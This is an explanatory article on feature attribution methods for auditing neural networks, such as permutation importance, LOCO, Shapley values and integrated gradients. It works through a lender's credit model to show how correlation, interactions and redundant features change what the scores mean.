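# Feature attribution for auditing large neural networks: methods, assumptions and reliability

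## What an attribution is and what an auditor can ask of it

Feature attribution methods describe what a trained model relies on by giving each input a number for how much it matters to the model's output or accuracy. Statisticians use these numbers to find variables worth studying, and engineers use them to find faults. Auditors, who may work for a regulator or for the company that owns the model, use them to support statements such as "this model relies mainly on income". Such a statement can mean several things, and a method that supports one meaning may not support another.

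### A lender's network

A lender might train a neural network on a table of its past loans. Each row is a loan, and the columns hold the borrower's income, postcode, monthly rent and other facts. The lender also knows whether each borrower repaid. Once trained, the network is a fixed function f that takes a new applicant's row x and returns f(x), the estimated probability that the applicant will default.

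The *loss* L(y, f(x)) is a number that grows as the prediction f(x) moves away from the true outcome y, and training adjusts the network until the average loss on past loans is low. A *feature* is the unit that receives a score, here a column, and an *attribution* is a set of scores, one for each feature. An attribution is *local* if it concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant got 8 per cent, and *global* if it concerns a whole dataset, such as how much of the network's accuracy over all applicants depends on postcode. A column may matter a great deal for a few applicants but hardly at all on average, so its local and global scores can differ and both be correct.

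An auditor is most likely to ask about the postcode column. Upstart, an American lending platform, collects no demographic information from its applicants and estimates it from their location and surname, according to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*. A network that has the address could in principle infer some of the same information.

### Three choices behind every score

Whoever computes a score has to decide which unit to score, what to put in its place, and how to sum up the effect.

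The unit being scored can be a column in a table, a pixel or patch in an image, or a token (a word or a fragment of one), sentence or document in a prompt. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats scoring a network's internal components, such as neurons or layers, as the same problem with a different unit. The choice of unit can affect the scores even in a table. If rent and postcode carry nearly the same information, removing either one may barely change the model's output because the other is still there, while removing both as a single "housing" unit may change it a lot.

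A network with an input for rent needs some number there to run, so "removing" rent means replacing its value. The *replacement rule* determines the new value. The simplest rule is to use a *baseline*, a fixed reference value. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example from lending, in which the attribution used to produce the reasons for a refusal fills in the missing characteristics with those of a reference applicant who passes. *Marginal replacement* draws the new value from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the other columns. *Conditional replacement* draws it from the feature's distribution among applicants who match on the other columns.

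Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 a year, lives in a cheap outer district and pays £600 a month in rent. A marginal draw might give her the rent of somebody in the city centre, say £2,900 a month. Her rent would then be £34,800 a year, more than her whole income, so such an applicant could hardly exist. A conditional draw considers only people in her district with about her income, and might give her a rent of £640, which leaves her almost unchanged.

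The remaining choice is the summary, which can be a change in output, a change in loss or a slope. Suppose the network returns 8 per cent for the real applicant, 8 per cent when her rent is replaced by the conditional draw of £640, and 31 per cent when it is replaced by the marginal draw of £2,900. (A real method would average over many draws.) The output changes by 23 points for the marginal draw and does not change for the conditional one. To calculate the change in loss, the auditor must also know how the loan ended. The usual logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. Moving from 8 to 31 per cent raises this loss by 0.29 if she repaid and lowers it by 1.35 if she defaulted. A change in output therefore shows that the network responds to rent, and a change in loss shows whether that response makes the prediction better or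 worse. A slope is the rate at which the output changes when rent moves by a tiny amount. If the output is flat between £500 and £900, the slope at £600 is zero, and an auditor who looks only at that slope will miss the jump at higher rents.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, described 26 published methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it condenses the results into a score or a selection. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report the assumptions next to the scores. That seems right, because an auditor can learn little from an importance of 0.2 for postcode without knowing the assumptions behind it.

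### Four questions that sound alike

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort notions of importance by what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. For an audit of the lender's network, four questions need separating:

- Does this fixed model use the feature?
- Would the output change if the feature changed?
- Does the feature carry information about the outcome that the other features lack?
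- Does the feature cause the outcome in the world?

The network does not use postcode if some function of the other columns alone returns the same output as f for every possible row. Two rows that differ only in postcode but get different outputs prove that it does use postcode. Proving that it does not is harder, because "every possible row" includes rows that no applicant has ever had. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that subtracts one feature from another when the two are always equal. The lender's network might do this with rent, if the table stores it once from the application form and again from the bank statement. The network would then use both columns, even though the difference is zero for every real applicant.

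The replacement rule can determine whether a feature the model never uses gets credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers a model with two yes/no features that always agree, where the output equals the first feature. If the first is "high rent" and the second is "expensive postcode", and each is true of half the applicants, the expected output is 1/2 when both values are unknown. Suppose only the postcode is then revealed, and it is expensive. Under conditional replacement, the missing rent must also be high, so the expected output rises to 1 and the postcode gets credit. With the averaging used in the paper, both features score 1/4, although the model never uses the postcode. Under marginal replacement, the missing rent still has a 1/2 chance of being high, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and the postcode scores zero.

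Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement is the correct rule. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores under each rule, then set up to ten features to their average values in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test favours the marginal rule: changing one feature and leaving the rest alone ignores the other features, just as marginal replacement does. In a second test, with real gene data and a simulated drug response, the conditional ranking recovered more of the genes that drove the response. Marginal replacement is still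 the better guide to whether a fixed model uses a feature, but it can produce unrealistic inputs, such as applicants who pay more rent than they earn.

Whether changing a feature changes the output depends on the applicant and on the size of the change. A network may use postcode only for incomes below £40,000, in which case an applicant earning £90,000 gets the same output wherever she lives. If the network does not use postcode at all, editing it changes nobody's output, but one unchanged output does not show that the network never uses postcode.

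"Changed" is also ambiguous. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the value given to the algorithm from the person's true attribute, and they consider changes to the input only. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately drops that distinction, so that changing one real-world feature also changes the features it affects. If the applicant moves to a cheaper district, her rent falls too, and the output may change even if the network doesn't use postcode. An auditor who wants to know how the software behaves should therefore edit only the postcode input, while an applicant who asks what she could do to get the loan needs to know the effect of actually moving.

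The question about information concerns the data, not the network. Postcode adds no information if default is equally common in every postcode among applicants who match on all the other columns. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It differs from having no association with default at all, as Ewald and colleagues show with two small examples. If one feature is a noisy copy of another that fully determines the outcome, the copy is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. If two yes/no features are independent coin tosses and the outcome is "yes" exactly when they differ, neither feature helps predict the outcome alone, but together they determine it. A network may also miss information in the data, so postcode can be informative even if the model does not use it.

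A feature has a causal effect on repayment if changing it in the world, and letting everything downstream follow, would change repayment. Probing the network cannot show whether it would. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, also warns that a high score does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that association and causation coincide when a feature's values are assigned at random and every value of interest can occur, but postcodes are not assigned at random.

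The answers can differ for the same column. In one hypothetical town, default depends only on income and rent, and each district has a single rent level. Network A uses income and rent. Network B also uses income, but splits the weight on rent equally between the applicant's rent and the district's rent level, which it derives from the postcode. Both networks return the same output for every real applicant, so accuracy tests on real applicants cannot distinguish them. In a second hypothetical town, rents are equal everywhere, but one postcode lies beside a factory that is about to close, and the lender has no column for employer. Network C uses postcode only for applicants who earn below £40,000, and the applicant in question earns £90,000.

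| Postcode in | Does the model use it? | Does editing it change this applicant's output? | Does it add information? | Does it cause default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | No | No | No | Yes, through rent |
| Network B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through rent |
| Network C | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the second town, the postcode predicts default because it indicates who works at the factory, so moving a worker to another district would not save their job.

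Raskutti and colleagues also give conditions under which a model's use of a feature must match the information the feature adds. The outcome has to be an exact function of the features, with no noise, the model has to be that function, and the other features must not determine the one in question. Loan repayment doesn't meet the no-noise condition, since people lose jobs and fall ill after the lender has made its decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives different sufficient conditions under which attribution to the model matches evidence about the outcome. The model's probabilities must be the true ones, and the replacement must be conditional, with the averaging done on probabilities. An auditor would have to establish these properties before using one score to describe both the model and the outcome.

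A concern about discrimination needs the same care. An auditor who asks whether postcode is a stand-in for ethnicity is asking whether postcode reveals something about ethnicity that the other columns do not. This is the question about added information, with ethnicity in place of default. Raskutti and colleagues point out that common definitions of fairness differ in this same way, because they require the protected attribute to be irrelevant in different senses.

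### Why many correlated columns make the answers harder

A credit model can have many more inputs than three columns. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents a network for predicting credit default, in use at a lender, that combines table columns with a summary of each customer's transaction history. One transaction written as text takes about 55 tokens, so an input of 2,048 tokens holds only about 37 transactions. An auditor who scored that text token by token would have about two thousand features for a few weeks of shopping. *CADENCE* (2026) lists Nubank, Visa and Featurespace among the companies that have trained networks on such histories.

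With many features, most combinations of values never occur. A table with 27 columns, each split only into "high" and "low", has about 134 million possible combinations. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, the company's training data contains just over 100 million repayment events, which is very large for lending but still less than one event per combination. The events are also spread unevenly because the columns depend on each other. Most real applicants have combinations in which income, district and rent fit together, and the other combinations are nearly empty. A marginal draw can easily land in an empty region, where the network *extrapolates*, meaning that it returns a number without having had any data there to learn from. A conditional draw avoids the empty regions in principle, but in practice it requires the distribution of rent given the 26 other columns. Hardly any two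 applicants match on all 26, so the analyst has to fit another model to supply the draws and then trust it.

Strong dependence between features can also make scores understate their importance. When many columns share a signal, each adds little to the others, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that scores based on what a feature adds can be zero or near zero even for features that carry a substantial part of the signal. An auditor could score rent, postcode and neighbourhood income one at a time, conclude that none of them matters, and miss that the network relies heavily on where people live.

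Attribution methods disagree much less if the model is linear and the features are independent. In a linear model, each unit of a feature adds the same amount to the output, whatever the values of that feature and the others. Features are independent if an applicant's values for the other features give no information about the value of this one.

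## A linear model with independent features, where the methods agree

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a linear model that predicts how much money it will lose on each loan: f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with one *coefficient* β for each feature. Assume the features are independent, each has variance 1, and the true loss is f(x) plus random noise unrelated to the features. The lender measures error by squared loss. The scores then follow from a few lines of algebra.

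### The scores in closed form

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a fixed model's loss when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the data. Shuffling replaces each applicant's value x with the value x′ of another applicant chosen at random, which moves the prediction by β(x′ − x). The expected squared error rises by β² times the average of (x′ − x)². Since x and x′ are independent and each has variance 1, that average is 2 and the importance score is 2β². Hooker and Mentch (2019) derive the same result in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, but as a sum over the data, so their score must be divided by the number of rows to match this one.

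*LOCO* (leave-one-covariate-out) is the loss of accuracy when the lender retrains the model without the feature. Because the features are independent, the others don't help predict the missing one, and the new model can do no better than assume its mean. The prediction is then off by β(x − mean), and the squared error rises by β² on average. Permutation importance is twice as large because it replaces the feature's value with a random draw, whose variance adds to that of the original value, while the mean adds none.

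With the mean as the baseline for a single prediction, mean ablation sets one feature to its mean and records the change in output, β(x − mean). Gradient times difference gives the same result by multiplying the slope at the applicant's row, β, by (x − mean). Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, which is also β because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. A *Shapley value* is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features could be added. Under marginal replacement, the feature contributes β(x − mean) in every order, so its Shapley value is also β(x − mean). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves this equivalence for a linear model with a baseline of zero.

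Every method computes its scores from the coefficients, but the global scores use their squares and the local scores also depend on the applicant's feature values. Suppose a model predicts a loss, in hundreds of pounds, of 5 − 2 × income + 1 × rent, with both features measured in standard deviations from their averages. Permutation importance is 8 for income and 2 for rent, and LOCO is 4 and 1. An applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average and whose rent is two above gets a prediction of 9, which is 4 above the average prediction. Each feature contributes 2 of those 4, although income's global scores are four times those of rent.

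Using the slope alone can reverse a local ranking. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine investing $100,000 at a growth factor of 1.05 and $1,000 at a growth factor of 10. The second investment has a much larger slope but contributes only $10,000 to the final capital, compared with $105,000 from the first.

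Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, show that the methods can disagree when the model is nonlinear. They extracted 32,768 features from the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise positive film reviews. Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times difference gave identical attributions for this classifier, as the algebra requires. For a small neural network trained on 116 of the features, the rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 (1 would mean the same ranking).

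When the methods agree because of algebra, their agreement is not evidence that the scores are right about anything else. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features inside GPT-2, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the linear classifier's scores. The correlation may be low partly because the classifier is a separate model and may not use the features the way GPT-2 does.

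### Correlated features

If rent and the district's rent level have correlation ρ and everything else stays the same, permutation importance for rent is still 2β². This is because the shuffled value is drawn from rent's marginal distribution, and the derivation did not use rent's relationship to the other features.

Conditional permutation instead draws the new rent conditional on the other features. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to predict rent from the other features and add the residual from another applicant's rent. The old and new rents share a prediction and differ only in their residuals. Each residual has variance 1 − ρ², so the score is 2β²(1 − ρ²).

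LOCO refits the model without rent, and the coefficient on the district's rent level grows from β₂ to β₂ + ρβ₁. The new model loses only the part of rent that the district's level doesn't predict, so the score is β₁²(1 − ρ²). *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the general form for a linear model as the dropped feature's squared coefficient times the variance in that feature that the other features leave unexplained.

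With β = 1 the scores for rent are:

| Correlation ρ | Permutation | Conditional permutation | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

All three numbers are calculated correctly. A lender who fears that a software fault will attach rents to the wrong applicants needs the 2, because the model would keep its current weights. A lender who wants to stop collecting rents, and will train a new model without them, needs the 0.19. The 0.38 also describes the existing model, but it measures only the model's use of the information in rent that the district's rent level doesn't provide. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, call the property measured by the 2 predictive sensitivity and the property measured by the 0.19 model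 necessity, and do not favor either.

Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the shrinkage of LOCO a problem, which they call "correlation distortion", because a user could read a score near zero as proof that the outcome does not depend on the feature. They correct for it by dividing LOCO by the unexplained variance, which turns 0.19 back into 1. But at ρ = 0.99 the divisor is 0.02, so any error in the LOCO estimate grows fiftyfold, and for identical features the ratio is zero over zero. The corrected score also no longer measures how much prediction error would rise if the lender dropped the column.

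A feature that is irrelevant to the outcome can also score above zero. When it is strongly correlated with another feature, their effects are hard to separate in training, and its estimated coefficient is often some way from zero. At ρ = 0.9, the variance of that coefficient is about five times what it would be without correlation. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that in a linear model the permutation importance of such a feature does not vanish as the test set grows. More test data only gives a more precise measurement of the mistaken coefficient's effect. The score correctly shows that the model uses the feature, even though the feature is irrelevant to the outcome.

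An auditor also cannot work out what two correlated features do together from their separate scores. If ρ = 0.9 and both coefficients are 1, removing both features raises the squared error by 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. If the second coefficient is −1 instead, the two features nearly cancel, and removing both raises the error by only 0.2. Every single-feature score in the table is the same in both cases. Hooker and Mentch make the general point and recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together, then retraining.

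### Interactions

An *interaction* occurs when the combined effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The simplest cases involve two yes/no features. Suppose x₁ = 1 if an applicant's stated income conflicts with her bank statement, and x₂ = 1 if her address conflicts with the electoral roll. One lender flags an application for fraud if at least one of these features is 1, and another only if both are. Both lenders flag an applicant with both conflicts, (1, 1), and neither flags the baseline, (0, 0).

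*Leave-one-out* ablates one feature at a time in the fixed model. Under the "or" rule, if one conflict is cleared, the other still triggers the flag, so both features score 0. Under the "and" rule, clearing either conflict removes the flag, so both score 1.

With two features, a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over two orders. Under "or", the first conflict added raises the flag and contributes 1, and the second contributes 0. Under "and", the first contributes 0 and the second 1. Each conflict comes first in one order and second in the other, so it scores ½ under both rules. The Shapley values therefore don't show whether an applicant must clear one conflict or both to remove the flag.

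The gradient methods need continuous versions of the rules, such as the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ for "or", and the product x₁x₂ for "and". At (1, 1) the "or" function has levelled off, so its slopes are zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this the saturation problem. Integrated gradients avoids it by averaging the slopes over the whole path, where the slope of "or" is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

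| Rule | Leave-one-out | Gradient times difference | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, here 1. Leave-one-out scores do not, since they total 0 for "or" and 2 for the other rule. These scores distinguish the two rules, but an auditor who sees only the zeros for "or" may conclude that neither conflict matters. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) criticizes leave-one-out for this reason and favors Shapley values, which are non-zero and equal.

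No formula that gives each feature a single score can fix this. Under "or", removing either feature alone changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by 1, so scores that match the single removals add up to 0 instead of 1. The 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues proves a general version for the methods it compares, which include integrated gradients and leave-one-out with a zero baseline. For these methods, the scores of the removed features add up to the change in output for every possible set of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In the paper's experiments, a shallow network that classified film reviews came close to the second case. It treated each word almost independently of the others, and all the methods agreed on it.

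An interaction also makes one feature's score depend on another's baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). When the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the integrated-gradients score of x₂ rises from ½ to 1, although the baseline of x₂ is still 0. In a linear model, the score of x₂ would not change.

The product is harder still to attribute when the features take the values −1 and +1. A *linear surrogate* is a linear model fitted to a network's outputs on altered inputs, whose weights serve as scores. When one is fitted to x₁x₂ over the four possible inputs, all equally likely, the best weight for x₁ is the average of x₁ times the output, which is the average of x₁²x₂. Since x₁² is always 1, this equals the average of x₂, which is zero. The weight for x₂ is zero for the same reason, and the surrogate predicts 0 for every input. Yet flipping either feature always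 flips the output. Permutation importance does detect this dependence, giving each feature a score of 2. An auditor can catch the surrogate's failure by checking its fit, since it explains none of the variation in the output.

### Redundant copies

Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider a table with many identical columns. The outcome depends on one of them, with β = 1, and the other coefficients are zero. They use a global Shapley value, calculated by training a model on each subset of columns and averaging the gain in accuracy from adding the column in question. The first copy added brings the whole gain of 1, and later copies bring nothing. With 100 copies, each comes first in 1% of orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 0.01. LOCO is 0 for all of them. A report that lists only features with more than 5% of the total would omit every column that carries the signal.

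Permutation importance can dilute the signal even more. Suppose training spreads the weight evenly over the 100 copies, as methods that penalise large squared coefficients tend to do, so each has a coefficient of 0.01. Shuffling one copy then raises the loss by 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. The 100 scores add up to 0.02, but shuffling all 100 columns as one unit raises the loss by 2.

Imperfect redundancy can also have this effect on Shapley values. *MinShap* (2026) uses a chain in which x₂ is x₁ plus noise, x₃ is x₂ plus noise, and the outcome is x₃ plus noise. Once x₃ is known, x₁ and x₂ add nothing, so their LOCO is zero. Averaged over the six possible orders, the Shapley values are 1/3 for x₁, 5/6 for x₂ and 11/6 for x₃. A positive Shapley value therefore does not prove that a feature adds information the others lack.

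Copying one feature can also change another feature's score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that the result depends on which columns the analyst counts as separate features. Suppose the lender in the "and" example stores the address conflict twice and flags an applicant if x₁ and at least one copy are 1. Every real applicant gets the same decision as before, but x₁ now triggers the flag in every order except those where it comes first. Its Shapley value therefore rises from ½ to 2/3, and the two copies get 1/6 each.

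### Assumptions and symptoms

In the table, "additive" means each feature's effect on the output does not depend on the other features. A linear model is additive, and so is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Method | Assumption behind the simple reading | Symptom when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Features are independent | An irrelevant feature scores above zero; copies that share the weight score almost nothing |
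| Conditional permutation | Features are independent | A feature the model uses heavily scores near zero because others predict it |
| LOCO | Features are independent | Each of two copies scores zero, though losing both would be costly |
| Leave-one-out | Model is additive | Both features score 0 under "or"; scores add up to too much under "and" |
| Gradient times difference | Slope is constant between baseline and input | Scores are zero where the output has levelled off |
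| Integrated gradients | Model is additive | "Or" and "and" get the same scores; one feature's score moves with another's baseline |
| Shapley values, marginal replacement | Model is additive | "Or" and "and" get the same scores |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement or retraining | Model is additive and features are independent | Unused features get credit; copies dilute one another |
| Linear surrogate | Model is close to linear over the sampled inputs | Both weights are zero for a product; the surrogate fits badly |

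## Permuting a feature, and what correlation does to the result

Auditors often start with permutation importance because it needs only the model's predictions and a table of cases with known outcomes. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works the same way on a neural network.

### The procedure

To score rent in the lender's network, an auditor would:

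1. Take loans that the network did not see in training and calculate its average loss on them.
2. Shuffle the rent column, so that each applicant gets another applicant's rent and keeps everything else.
3. Run the same network on the altered table and calculate the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

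Suppose the loss is 0.210 on the original table and 0.248, 0.251 and 0.252 after three separate shuffles of the rent column. Rent's score is the average rise, about 0.040. The auditor then does the same for every other column.

The loans should be new to the network because it may have memorised some of its training loans. Shuffling a column also disrupts those memorised answers, so a feature can score as important on training data even if it doesn't help the network make predictions for new applicants.

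Repeating the shuffle removes only the randomness of the shuffle. The score also depends on which loans are in the test set, and the auditor can allow for that with a statistical test on the loan-by-loan differences in loss. That test covers one fixed network. To make a claim about what networks trained this way usually rely on, the auditor must train several of them on resampled data. The guidance that *xplainfi* collects suggests 10 to 15 resamples, with a t-test corrected for the overlap between them.

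### Extrapolation

Shuffling breaks the link between rent and repayment, as the auditor intends, but also the links between rent and every other column. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The lender's network would similarly have to extrapolate to people in cheap districts who pay city-centre rents, and its predictions for them count towards the average loss like any others.

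Hooker and Mentch show the effect in a small experiment where the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ is irrelevant. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1. A *Gaussian copula* with correlation 0.9 links them, so their ranks depend on each other as those of two correlated normal variables would. The 200 training points lie in a band along the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points cover the whole square.

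A random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ inside the band, but also varied with x₂ outside it. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes in one rectangle of the feature space, and the training points in a rectangle that reaches into an empty corner come from one end of the band or the other. Which end they come from can depend on x₂, so x₂ gets a positive score even though it is irrelevant.

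Neural networks went wrong in a different way. One hundred networks trained on the same kind of data made similar predictions near the band, but their predictions increasingly diverged farther from it. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the cause is related to the wild swings of high-degree polynomials outside their data. If so, two networks with the same accuracy on real applicants can get different permutation scores because their predictions differ on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

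Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, rule this out by assuming that the features' joint density stays above a fixed positive minimum everywhere in their range, so that no combination of values is missing. A model that is accurate on real data is then accurate on shuffled data too. A Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9 violates this assumption because its density falls to zero in the two empty corners, and a table of loan applicants will almost certainly violate it too. Conditional replacement does not need the assumption.

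### Hooker and Mentch's simulation

The main test in the same paper uses ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus slight noise. The first five features have a coefficient of 1, and the other five have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which a Gaussian copula links in some runs. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows at a time and trained a random forest, a linear model and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units.

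With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear model still ranked every feature correctly. The true relationship in this test is linear, so the linear model extrapolated accurately to the shuffled rows.

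In another version, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8 and should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. Correlation again moved them up the ranking. The effect of a weak correlation disappeared in larger samples, but the effect of a strong one only shrank and was still present with 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch calculated these scores on the training data, so memorisation may have contributed to them. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the test with their own software. The forest's scores for the correlated pair rose again, but this time the network's stayed close to their values for independent features. On fresh data, the network's average squared error was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, so it had learned the function almost perfectly. The forest's error was 0.12. A network that has found a simple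 true function may extrapolate it well, so the inflation that Hooker and Mentch saw is a risk with neural networks, not a certainty. An auditor can't tell which case applies from accuracy on real data, because the inflation depends on how the network behaves away from that data.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* tested deep networks on 300 rows of data with 100 features in ten correlated blocks. Only five features affected the outcome. As the correlation grew, plain permutation flagged irrelevant features more often than the intended 5 per cent, while conditional permutation kept to that rate at every correlation tested, up to 0.8. The two methods were about equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones, but plain permutation was less reliable for deciding which features to count as relevant. This matters to an auditor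 who has to say whether the network's use of postcode reflects a real effect on the outcome.

### An error and a change of question

Correlation affects these comparisons in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is extrapolation error, the gap between the network's score and the score the true function would get on the same shuffled rows. The second appears when the auditor switches from marginal to conditional replacement, even if the network matches the true function exactly.

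Borgonovo and colleagues calculate scores for the true function in Hooker and Mentch's test. The score for x₁ is 0.1667 when the features are independent, and its conditional score is 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. These are simulation estimates, and those for the independent features also moved, by about 5 per cent. The score for x₁ shrank, as rent's did in the linear model, even though the function was the same and the calculation involved no extrapolation.

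The paper proves that the two kinds of permutation estimate different quantities. For a perfect model and squared loss, unrestricted permutation gives twice an index that is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. Conditional permutation gives twice the *total index*, which is the variance left in the outcome once every other feature is known.

Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless use the conditional value as the ground truth for both. By that standard, their network's unrestricted score for x₁ is about five times too high. But the true function would also score 0.1667 if x₁ were shuffled freely, so the network made hardly any extrapolation error. Its score was a good measure of how strongly the function responds to x₁.

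*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the conditional question with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears among patients who are equally ill. The conditional score is the useful one for a scientist who wants to know what to measure. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, accepts that a feature with no effect of its own can score highly because it is correlated with another feature. It calls this "not outright wrong", since there are different concepts of importance.

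The difference can be very large when a model subtracts one feature from its near-copy, as the lender's network might with two records of rent. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, x₂ was almost an exact copy of x₁, and neither was related to the outcome. A linear model with interaction terms, trained on 7,000 rows, explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in new data, but it included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. These terms nearly cancel, but shuffling x₁ alone stops that. By the formula for a linear model, this adds about 0.26 to a squared error of only 0.01. The conditional scores of both features were close to zero.

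Ewald and colleagues also prove that, for any model, a non-zero conditional score implies that the feature adds information about the outcome. The proof assumes exact scores, with new values drawn from the true conditional distribution. A zero score does not prove that the feature adds nothing, because the model may have failed to learn the connection. Unless the features are independent of each other among cases with the same outcome, a non-zero unrestricted score does not support even the weaker claim that the feature is associated with the outcome.

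When plain and conditional permutation disagree on real data, it can be impossible to tell whether plain permutation is wrong or the two methods are measuring different things. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, from brain scans and social variables. Plain permutation selected 66 brain inputs, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. The paper calls those 16 spurious, but they could equally be measurements that the network uses and that other brain measurements can replace. The paper acknowledges that the right answer for these data is unknown.

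### Drawing the new value conditionally

The methods for conditional permutation differ in how they learn which rents are plausible for an applicant.

Strobl and colleagues use the fitted forest to divide the feature space into cells, then permute rent only among applicants in the same cell. This works if rent is nearly independent of the other features inside each cell. Large cells leave some of the correlation in place, while very small ones leave few rents to exchange. The analyst also decides which features count as related to rent, and Debeer and Strobl (2020) show in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* that the threshold for this decision makes the score more conditional or more marginal. A neural network has no such partition, so the auditor must fit separate trees that predict rent from the other columns.

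The scores from this scheme can also be unstable. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* reports that some forest settings reversed the usual bias, so that uncorrelated features scored higher than equally influential correlated ones, and that the scores varied greatly.

Residual permutation, which Borgonovo and colleagues credit to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, needs no cells, because it adds another applicant's prediction error to each applicant's predicted rent. It assumes that these errors have the same distribution for everyone. That is doubtful here, because rents vary more in the city centre than in a cheap outer district. If the applicant's predicted rent is £640 and she gets an error of −£700 from somebody in the centre, her new rent is −£60. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same problem with two strongly correlated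 features that lie between 0 and 1. Some of the new points fell outside that range.

To fix this, they convert each value to its rank, and each rank to the matching value of a standard normal variable. They permute the residuals on this scale and then convert back, so new rents always stay between the lowest and highest rents in the table. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other, the new rows follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. A second version replaces the residual step with *knockoffs*, artificial feature copies that statisticians mainly use for feature selection.

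A Gaussian copula allows each feature any distribution but restricts how features can be related. It cannot represent income that rises with age until middle age and then falls, and postcodes have no natural ranks to convert. In such cases the method may still improve on free shuffling, but the proof no longer applies.

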